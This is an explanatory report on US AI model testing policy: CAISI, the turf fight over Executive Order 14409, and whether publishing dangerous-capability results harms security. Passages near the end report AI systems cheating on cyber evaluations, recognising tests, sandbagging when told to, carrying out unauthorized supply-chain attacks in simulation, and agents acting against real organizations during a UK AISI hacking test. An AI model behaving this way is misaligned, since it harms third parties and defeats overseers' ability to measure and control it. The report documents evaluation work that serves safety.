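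The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputed the trend in CAISI's chart, where the gap between American and Chinese models appears to widen. An index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, showed a roughly constant gap. The disagreement concerns the chart more than the written findings, where CAISI wrote only that the American lead tends to be about eight months. The Decoder added that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". Lutnick's comments on the 2025 report make that suspicion reasonable, but an agency that only wanted to discredit DeepSeek would hardly have announced that the company's new model was cheaper than the American alternative.

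The cost comparison is narrow, though. CAISI ruled out American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge). That left only GPT-5.4 mini, so the result would be little help to a buyer choosing between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. CAISI then compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, which makes the comparison like-for-like but leaves out the cost of failed tasks. It also excluded PortBench, because CAISI's method could not handle the benchmark's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

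CAISI does not seem to have answered these criticisms directly. In May it promised a description of PortBench and a longer account of its scoring. The closest thing to a reply is the appendix to its July report on GLM-5.2, which explains how CAISI drew its trend lines and their uncertainty bands. Readers can use those bands to judge whether the data rule out a constant gap.

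## Which officials and agencies wanted to run AI testing?

By the time the Journal reported the June order, officials had been arguing for about two months over which part of the government should test AI models. The Commerce Department already had CAISI. ONCD wanted to give intelligence agencies a much larger role, the Treasury was gaining influence over AI policy, and some of the president's advisers saw little need for a new system.

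### Mythos Preview and the change of policy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access to only about 50 companies instead of releasing it generally. Uren (2026) reports in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* that Mozilla fixed about 270 bugs in Firefox with the help of Mythos Preview and other models. The White House was alarmed because the same skill could help someone break into a bank or a power company.

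Before Anthropic's Mythos model, the administration had mostly treated AI safety as a pretext for regulation. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at a Paris summit in February 2025. After Mythos, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies, while the NSA used the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Other agencies now wanted Mythos, so officials had to look for ways around their own rules.

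OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, so officials could not treat the problem as limited to one company.

David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar and its leading advocate of deregulation, left that job in late March, shortly before the Mythos announcement. Tech Brew's *The AI laissez-faire era may be over* reports that Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Bessent filled his role, and that people saw both as more concerned with security. Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and Wiles listened to him. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* later called Wiles the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the eight months that followed.

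It is hard to know how much Mythos would have changed if Sacks had stayed. He did not think American models were the main danger. In May he told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced cyber abilities within about six months, and that the government should prepare by strengthening its own systems. He also kept a seat on a presidential advisory council and, more importantly, could still reach Trump by phone.

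### ONCD against the Commerce Department

Around the time of its late-April meetings with industry, ONCD was also discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments, Axios reported. One source said work on the framework began before Mythos. The framework covered only AI used by governments, but it would have put the military in charge of work similar to CAISI's.

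When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, it described itself as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and research on commercial AI. Lutnick had used almost the same words in 2025. Few people in the White House wanted the job then, but several did by May 2026.

The next day, National Economic Council Director Kevin Hassett suggested that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". Within hours, Wiles wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Hassett later denied that anyone wanted a large new bureaucracy to approve AI.

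CAISI's announcement disappeared from the NIST website on Friday, May 8. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that someone told CAISI's staff to take the page down without explaining why. By the following Monday the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's general website, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" in the White House.

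The removed text described CAISI's work in general terms and contained no test results. It was more likely removed because someone in the White House objected to Commerce announcing a testing program while the president's own policy was unsettled than because it posed a security risk. The text mentioned that developers often hand over models with reduced safeguards, which arguably advertised a target for foreign spies, but CAISI could have deleted that sentence and kept the rest. The person who objected may have worked for ONCD, or may have been another official who disliked any talk of government testing so soon after Hassett's remark.

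The dispute became public on May 11, when the Washington Post published *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku. One of their sources called it a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national security aides. According to MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides*, which quotes the Post at length, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had proposed a large center for evaluating new models. The center would sit inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies. Commerce officials opposed the proposal.

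The two sides also differed over how strict testing should be. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, but one source told the Post that some people in the intelligence community and elsewhere thought testing "needs to be mandatory". The Post wrote that moving testing to the intelligence agencies could bring closer scrutiny of security risks, because Commerce under Trump had focused on helping American companies compete with China.

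### The draft order and its postponement

About a week later, people familiar with a planned executive order told reporters that the NSA would probably handle classified testing of unreleased models. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), this suggested that the White House preferred the intelligence community to lead.

Gizmodo printed the leaked draft in full in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Under the draft, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA would have to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 90 days before they planned to release it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

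The draft required the three lead agencies to consult the director of NIST, which is part of Commerce, when designing the process, but not when deciding which models it covered. For that decision, it named the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. It did not mention CAISI, so The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* is wrong to claim that the draft gave CAISI "a formal mandate". The draft also left out ONCD's proposed intelligence center, so Cairncross did not get everything he had asked for either.

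The Treasury's leading role puzzled people in industry. One source pointed out to Axios that CISA and NIST usually lead the government's work on software flaws, and asked what expertise the Treasury had. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that the Treasury's role may simply reflect Bessent's influence after Mythos.

Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Politico also reported that too few chief executives could attend, but Sacks's intervention fits better with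 the reason Trump gave.

Sacks argued that a voluntary review could become compulsory and slow American companies down. He also told Trump that the companies were already cooperating with the government. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) cites CAISI's testing agreements as an example of that cooperation. CAISI's success in signing up developers therefore helped the case against giving the government a larger testing role.

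Bessent and Cairncross did not know in advance that Trump would postpone the order. Both then joined a group under Wiles that tried to revive it, according to WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. The Pentagon mostly stayed out of the drafting. Commerce Secretary Lutnick did too, despite his interest, partly because CAISI already gave him early access to new models. Commerce seems to have lost ground partly because Lutnick had less to gain from the order than his rivals did.

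On June 2 Trump signed a version that cut the early access period from 90 days to 30. The NSA kept the final say over which models it covered, and NIST was still one of the bodies to be consulted, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

### Who won?

The Journal judged the executive order a win for Bessent and Cairncross. That seems right as far as CAISI is concerned, since the order gave the new testing process to agencies outside Commerce. But Politico had reported that Bessent pushed for action because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly, and in mid-June Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a growing clash between them. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that ONCD reportedly led much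 of the drafting, yet the order gave the Treasury a share in running the tests and ONCD the right to be consulted.

Commerce was suddenly at the center of AI policy, even though its testing unit, CAISI, was under orders not to publish its evaluations. In the same week as the Journal's story, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and a senior official praised him to Axios for "fixing a problem".

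The officials who told the Journal that the executive order duplicated CAISI's work had a point, at least on cybersecurity, because CAISI already tested unreleased models for hacking ability with help from NSA specialists. Frazier and Rozenshtein saw the draft largely as an extension of CAISI's arrangement with a coordinating function added. The order's defenders could answer that the earlier testing was too weak. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that intelligence agencies' past reviews of models had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, and that the government now felt ready to take a model and test it alone.

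### The case for each side

CAISI's main advantage was that it was already testing AI models. Commerce officials pointed to its evaluation system and its staff with advanced degrees in AI. Transformer reports that many people consider CAISI's technical talent among the strongest in Washington, and that its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

Companies take a risk when they volunteer unreleased models, and Commerce officials also argued that they would stop doing so if spy agencies ran the tests. The officials thought other countries would come to see American safety testing as a weapon. The first worry is plausible for a voluntary system, but Anthropic had let the NSA test Mythos even while fighting the Pentagon in court, so at least one developer was willing to work with an intelligence agency.

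CAISI also covers more subjects than the NSA. Uren points out that AI companies worry about biological and chemical weapons too, which are outside the NSA's expertise. A process built around hacking could miss a model whose main danger is biological.

The NSA's best argument is that it knows how real attacks work. CAISI can measure whether a model solves a hacking challenge, but the NSA breaks codes and hacks foreign systems, so it should be better able to judge whether the same model would help against a well-defended target. It can also compare a model's methods with classified information about what foreign governments can already do, which CAISI cannot fully use in its unclassified evaluations. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy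 agencies to lack early access* (2026).

This is a strong case for giving the NSA access but a weaker one for putting it in charge. Himes himself wanted Commerce to have a role. Senator Budd praised the NSA's cyber expertise and asked the White House to let the agency work with CAISI. Uren also thought the intelligence agencies should take part but not run the whole process.

Both sides had limited capacity. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, according to Transformer. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that it could review every model in a 90-day queue, given that developers had once released six in three months. The Brennan Center points out that CISA, one of the agencies that gained from the order, had lost a third of its staff.

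### How much of the June order was rivalry?

Rivalry probably explains a good part of the June order. Cairncross helped give the instruction, and weeks earlier his office had proposed a competing center. Without public reports, CAISI would find it harder to prove that it should keep its testing role. The removal of the May announcement also suggests that people in the White House were willing to restrict what CAISI told the public even when no sensitive finding was involved.

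There are reasons not to conclude more than that. Cairncross's job is cybersecurity, and he might have worried about publishing a new model's hacking skills even if he had no interest in running tests. He and Bessent had also largely won by June 2, so they had less need to weaken CAISI. The order reportedly let CAISI continue testing, which one would not expect from officials determined to replace it. The motives can also overlap, since someone who sincerely thinks AI testing is intelligence work will want both to move it to the NSA and to keep the results secret.

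The most useful evidence would be the messages that led to the order. If the NSA had warned that a particular finding about Mythos could help attackers, the security explanation would be much stronger. A complaint from ONCD that CAISI's reports confused companies about whom to deal with would point to rivalry. It would also help to know what the order covered. If it covered price comparisons or studies of Chinese censorship, which don't reveal dangerous abilities, it would be hard to explain by security alone.

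It would also help to know whether officials asked anyone else to keep similar findings private. If the White House did not object when OpenAI and Anthropic published UK AISI's findings in their system cards, but held back comparable work by CAISI, it was probably less concerned about the information than about who was publishing it. The comparison isn't exact, though, because disclosing a weakness in a model's safeguards, which the developer can fix, may be safer than disclosing in detail what the model can do without them.

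## What did the executive order of June 2 set up?

Officials reportedly tied CAISI's pause to the implementation of Executive Order 14409. Section 2 of the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening the defenses of military and civilian networks. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where the government and companies can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI for hacking.

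Section 3 of the order covers the testing of AI models and has two main parts, both due within 60 days, by August 1, 2026. The first is a classified benchmarking process, which agencies can build on their own. The second is a voluntary framework, which needs developers' cooperation because an executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot by itself bind a private company.

### The benchmark and the threshold

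The Treasury, the NSA and CISA must jointly develop a benchmarking process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST.

The order names no tests and leaves these agencies to decide which models count as covered frontier models. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers, points out that the order does not define the term. The agencies could set the threshold at a certain success rate on hacking challenges like those CAISI uses, choose a single feat such as breaking into a defended network without human help, or rely on expert judgment.

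The order then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. The phrase could mean setting the threshold or deciding that a particular model has reached it. *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, and *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, both take it to mean the decision about a particular model. That reading makes more sense, since the order's previous sentence already assigns setting the threshold to the three agencies together.

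Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that this decision belongs to the head of an intelligence agency, not to a civilian body like NIST. As in the leaked draft, the NSA director must consult several other officials, but NIST is not among them. The order does not list the Treasury either, even though the Treasury helps build the test.

Under the order's wording, a developer can decline the program but not the label, as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). However, the NSA cannot benchmark an unreleased model that it does not have, and section 3 gives it no power to demand one. It could test the model after release, like any other customer. That would be too late for early access, though the label might still matter to buyers or to officials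 considering other measures.

### Who may see an assessment

The agencies are to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". Budd took this to mean that the NSA director decides when sharing is appropriate, but the text better fits a reading in which all three agencies decide. The order assigns sharing to all three, and its sentence about the NSA director concerns only a "determination", which more naturally refers to the threshold or the label. Budd may still be right in practice, because the other two agencies would probably hesitate to release something that the NSA wanted to keep secret.

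The phrase "as appropriate" lets the agencies share very little. The order leaves unclear whether "researchers" includes academics or only people who work for AI companies. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to sue for its own model's results.

The order calls for a classified benchmarking process but does not specify whether every result is classified too. The agencies could keep the test questions secret and still give a company an unclassified verdict, such as "above the threshold". If they also classify the detailed results, only people with security clearances could read them. Hickok worries that some of the developers' own staff then couldn't learn how their model did. She also points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal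 agencies for Congress.

Section 3 of the order has the government assess the models, but the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process "against which industry may assess their models". That sounds like a test that companies can run themselves. Companies could run a secret test only if the agencies gave it to employees with clearances, and the order does not mention any such arrangement.

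### Thirty days of access

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, to help protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

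The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model. Wiley and others describe it as a period before the model's release, which is easy to mistake for release to the public. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners can have a model before everyone else. The public might get the model a week after the partners do, a year after, or never.

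Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government one week and still follow the order. Theo Bearman, whose comments Rosen and O'Brien include, warns that outside testers already have trouble reaching firm conclusions in the time companies give them.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes this as an explicit prohibition on creating one, which is a slight overstatement. The clause stops officials from using section 3 as authority for a license, but does not stop them from restricting a model under another law. The administration did so ten days after signing the order, when it used export controls against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration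 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that such pressure made the framework "voluntary" only in name.

### An imagined model goes through the process

Suppose an American company has built a closed model called Heron. It plans to give Heron to several banks and power companies on October 15 and to the public on November 15. If the company takes part fully and the NSA finds that Heron is above the threshold, the text implies roughly these steps.

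| Step | What happens | Who sees the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early September | The company submits Heron, and the government runs the classified benchmark | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA; the company and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Mid-September | The NSA director labels Heron a covered frontier model | The officials he consults; presumably the company learns of the label |
| September 15 to October 14 | The government has access to Heron and can study it further | Agencies with access; the order does not guarantee the company a report |
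| October 15 | The banks and power companies get Heron | The order promises these partners access to the model, but not to its results |
| November 15 | The company releases Heron to the public | The order has no provision for telling the public anything |

If Heron had fallen below the threshold, the process would have ended in September. The company could then have released the model whenever it liked, and outsiders would not necessarily have known that the government had tested it.

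The company and the government might also still disagree on October 14 about a flaw in Heron's safeguards. The order has no procedure for settling the disagreement. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that the company could apparently go ahead with the release, but would know the government might retaliate.

CAISI could test Heron during the same weeks under its own agreement with the company. The order does not end such agreements or require CAISI to repeat the NSA's work. It also gives CAISI no right to see the NSA's findings, so the two agencies could reach different conclusions about the same model without either knowing why.

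### Does the order support the halt on CAISI's reports?

The order does not name CAISI, and it neither forbids nor requires CAISI to publish its evaluations. The word "publication" appears twice, once in the clause about licensing, where it refers to publishing AI models, and once in a line that makes the Department of War pay for publishing the order itself. Section 5 preserves departments' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department kept whatever authority it had to publish or withhold CAISI's work.

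Some parts of the order give officials a reason to review certain reports before publication. If CAISI's staff help design the benchmark through NIST's consulting role, they cannot publish what they learn about its secret contents. The government's access to covered models is also subject to "nondisclosure requirements", which could keep a company's technical details out of a report even if they aren't classified.

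CAISI's own scores could also help people estimate the secret threshold for labeling a model. In its May report, GPT-5.5 did much better than Opus 4.6 on a set of hacking challenges. If people learned that the NSA had labeled GPT-5.5 but not Opus 4.6, they could guess that the threshold lay between the two models' abilities. The guess would be rough, because the NSA's test may measure different skills, but officials could reasonably want to consider this risk before CAISI published its next set of scores.

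These reasons apply mainly to cyber results for American models. When the Journal reported the halt on June 9, the agencies still had more than seven weeks to build the benchmark. A short pause while they worked out where the benchmark overlapped with CAISI's tests would make sense, and would fit Gizmodo's account of the halt as temporary. The order's text gives much less support for a permanent ban.

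### A narrower scope than CAISI's

The classified process measures only hacking and related abilities, so it leaves out the biological and chemical risks in CAISI's mandate. CAISI can still look for those risks in an unreleased model, but only if the developer gives it access.

Bearman wants the label to account for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with a model's ability to speed up AI research. His colleague Joe O'Brien sees a different gap, because companies may use their most capable models internally for a long time or never release them. The order's access period is counted back from a planned release to partners, so it is unclear how the schedule would apply to a model that a company keeps to itself.

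The benchmark and the voluntary framework also differ in how they cover foreign and open-weight models. The benchmark in section 3(a) covers "AI models" in general, so the NSA could run it on a Chinese model that anyone can download. The voluntary framework depends on developers choosing to work with the U.S. government, which Chinese companies are unlikely to do. In August the White House told developers that the testing program would leave out open-weight models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). These gaps make CAISI's work on such models harder to replace.

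### Can the chosen agencies do the work?

The Brennan Center doubts that the three agencies can do the job, and its case is strongest against CISA. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. As of June, it had not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office, and the White House had proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. The Treasury knows about threats to banks, but the Brennan Center thinks the department lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risks in general.

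Funding may also be a problem, because the order relies on money that agencies already have. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources they would have for technical work such as building the benchmark. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. Keeping the benchmark classified should offer some protection, but it makes outside help harder to use. Bearman finds no role for independent testers in the process and doubts that government staff alone can keep up with new models.

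The NSA is in a better position. The Brennan Center says the NSA has largely escaped steep cuts, though it mentions a politically motivated purge of the agency's leadership in 2025. The agency also had a head start in AI security. Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says* describes how General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, brought its AI security work together in a single center.

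The NSA also has practical experience with the kind of model that prompted the order, and few other testers can compare benchmark scores with work on real military networks. By August it was experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. It was also studying how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

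This experience is a good reason to have the NSA build the benchmark, but it could also make the agency less willing to share results. If the NSA finds that a model is good at breaking into a certain kind of foreign system, it may want to use that ability before telling anyone, including the developer. CISA, whose job is defense, would be the natural agency to argue for telling companies sooner, but its losses leave it with fewer people to do so.

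## Does publishing test results endanger national security?

No official appears to have publicly explained how a CAISI report could harm national security. The closest explanation is a line in the Journal's story, repeated by Gizmodo, about growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is about the models themselves, and it justifies secrecy only if reading a test report could help someone do more harm.

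A defender of secrecy could still make a serious case. The four arguments below are a reconstruction of it, and the officials may have had other reasons:

- Attackers could use published scores to decide which model to use, or to steal.
- Detailed findings could expose weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, either in a model's safeguards or in software that the model has managed to break into.
- Developers could train a model to do well on a published test, or to stay just below a published threshold.
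- Developers and intelligence agencies might share more with testers who keep their results secret.

### What Britain publishes

UK AISI offers the best available check on these arguments because it tests many of the same American models as CAISI, often with their safeguards off, and publishes far more.

In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had the model attack a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones", from start to finish. The attack requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

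On December 1, UK AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which it had spent five months building. Of the three OpenAI models that attempted it, the oldest, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, once in just over five hours for about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

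| | The Last Ones (April report) | Zero Energy (December report) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model in the report | Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Complete solutions | 3 of 10 attempts | 12 of 12 attempts |
| Next best model in the report | Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 of 32 steps | GPT-6 Astra, with 11 solutions in 11 finished attempts |
| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
| Defenses | Weak, with nobody responding | Stronger and partly automated, with nobody responding |

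UK AISI also published a technical report on Zero Energy. It describes the network's layout, its main defenses and what the models had to obtain, and discusses caveats at length, as Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. For example, the network was small and had no real users.

The institute does withhold some findings. It left its biology results out of the 2024 report on o1. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, omits the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

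### Would attackers learn which model to use?

They can usually find this out without a government's help. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Private testers publish scores too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of Irregular's "Hard" hacking challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

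Developers also publish figures that are arguably more useful to an attacker than a capability score. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A criminal could conclude that the older model, though weaker, would be easier to jailbreak.

The risk of theft is real. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos through a contractor by April 20. But Anthropic had already publicly described what Mythos could do, so a government score probably did not make the model a much more attractive target.

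Many attackers don't seem to look for the most capable model. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described attackers who combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. Price and easy access probably matter more to these attackers than a top ranking.

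The argument about scores may therefore be strongest for open-weight models. In July, UK AISI reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A criminal could use that finding to choose which model to download. But CAISI has written more about Chinese open-weight models than about any others, and an attacker could also download several and see which works best.

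Attackers could learn something new from scores if the developer has not announced the model or has not noticed one of its skills. But they would have to steal an unreleased model to use it. CAISI could avoid most of this risk by waiting until the model is released to publish its scores.

### Could a report expose unfixed weaknesses?

National security is the best argument for secrecy, but it applies mainly to details that public reports tend to leave out. CAISI's reports on particular models contain scores, task descriptions and summary findings. CAISI used a common jailbreak against DeepSeek, which attackers could have learned about elsewhere. UK AISI wrote in its trends report that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and that experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards, for certain malicious requests, as they did for a model released six months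 earlier. A buyer can learn something from both findings, but an attacker would still have to work out how to get past the safeguards.

Publishing results from Zero Energy comes closer to endangering national security. The company was fictional, but its network ran real software, and the models had to do original research to break in. A complete record of their work might help someone attack a real company. UK AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. This description shows how capable the models are without giving instructions.

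Security researchers usually report a flaw to the company privately and publish only after the company has had time to fix it. CAISI has already worked this way with OpenAI. In September 2025, UK AISI and the NCSC explored how to extend this practice to flaws in AI models' safeguards.

Some weaknesses have no quick fix, however. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique for producing jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems. A developer can block one prompt much more easily than a method for generating new ones. Developers also cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If testers waited for a complete fix in cases like these, they might never publish, and people who rely on the models would get no warning.

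Biology results are an even harder case. A software company can often fix a flaw in days, but nobody can fix the human body's vulnerability to a new pathogen that quickly, so publication gives defenders less to act on. UK AISI has still published some biology results. Its trends report says that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Publishing that number might encourage a would-be terrorist to try, which is a real harm, but it would not teach them any biology.

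### Could developers train for a published test?

If a test's questions are public, developers could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Models can also cheat during a test, as GPT-5 did on Cybench. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

A model might also recognize a test from a published description and behave differently. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an AI agent in a sealed-off environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. UK AISI has also found that models told to underperform can sometimes do so, which means a developer might be able to keep a model's score below a threshold.

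These are good reasons to keep test questions and exact pass marks private, as testers already do to some extent. UK AISI wrote its own biology and chemistry questions, and CAISI has not released PortBench. The reasons are much weaker for hiding results, because a developer that learns its model scored 73% cannot use that number to train the next one. Even a threshold need not be completely secret. OpenAI describes its "Critical" level in words, which reveals much less than a pass mark on a known test would.

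Hard tests don't stay hard for long, even when results are unpublished. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in November, before UK AISI had published anything about the model's performance on it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### Do developers share more when results stay secret?

The British evidence suggests that publication does not drive developers away. UK AISI regularly publishes its findings, and on September 28 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on the software supply chain (tampering with software that other programs depend on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI still gave the institute an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, with its cyber safeguards off.

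American developers were also willing to work with CAISI while it was still publishing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced their agreements four days after the DeepSeek V4 Pro report, and Microsoft announced a partnership with UK AISI on the same day.

This evidence is incomplete because outsiders can see the access that developers granted, but usually not the access they refused. CAISI had published no full report on an American model since 2024, so its new partners may have expected it to keep their results private. A company may also be happy for a government to announce that its model is exceptionally powerful, since that is good advertising, but less happy for the government to report that the model's safeguards are weak.

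The argument is stronger for intelligence agencies. The NSA could not compare a model's methods with secret information about foreign hackers and then publish everything it had learned. But an intelligence agency can contribute to a public report without disclosing all it knows. The NCSC, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design of Zero Energy and published its own advice on the day the results came out. GCHQ may well have kept other findings secret.

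### Has publication done harm in Britain?

There seems to be no public evidence that anyone has used a UK AISI report to carry out an attack. In early November, experts had not yet seen attacks rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

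That rise began about five months after the Mythos Preview report, and the NCSC's description does not suggest that the report caused it. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, while the report was about a closed model that few people could use. Still, attackers rarely explain how they chose their tools, and the Zero Energy results are only a few days old, so the absence of known harm is mildly reassuring at most.

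The benefits of publication are easier to see, though no easier to measure. The NCSC used the Zero Energy results to urge organizations to take systems off the internet where they could and to patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". It also expected open models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That forecast gives organizations a rough deadline. After the Mythos Preview evaluation, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

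The Mythos Preview report found that the model kept making progress as testers let it use more computing power. Willison (2026), who writes about software, quotes Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders may have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Attackers can read the same result and decide to spend more too, but they would probably discover the benefit of a bigger budget by using the model, whereas a company that has never tried to hack itself might not.

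It is unclear how many organizations followed the NCSC's advice. Software makers have been fixing flaws at record rates, but probably more because AI models are finding the flaws than because of government reports about the models.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to notice, including the testers' own. On July 28, 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Agents in a hacking test had used their internet access to act against real people and organizations. The institute disclosed this a week later in its *Incident Report*, which says it happened in ten of 122 runs. The accompanying technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), counts 19 instances of unauthorized action and says the attempts failed and, as far as the institute knew, did no real-world harm.

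The technical paper also explained what might have gone wrong. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access without explicitly telling them what not to do with it. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. In October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described new precautions, including live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. UK AISI hoped the account would help others doing similar work.

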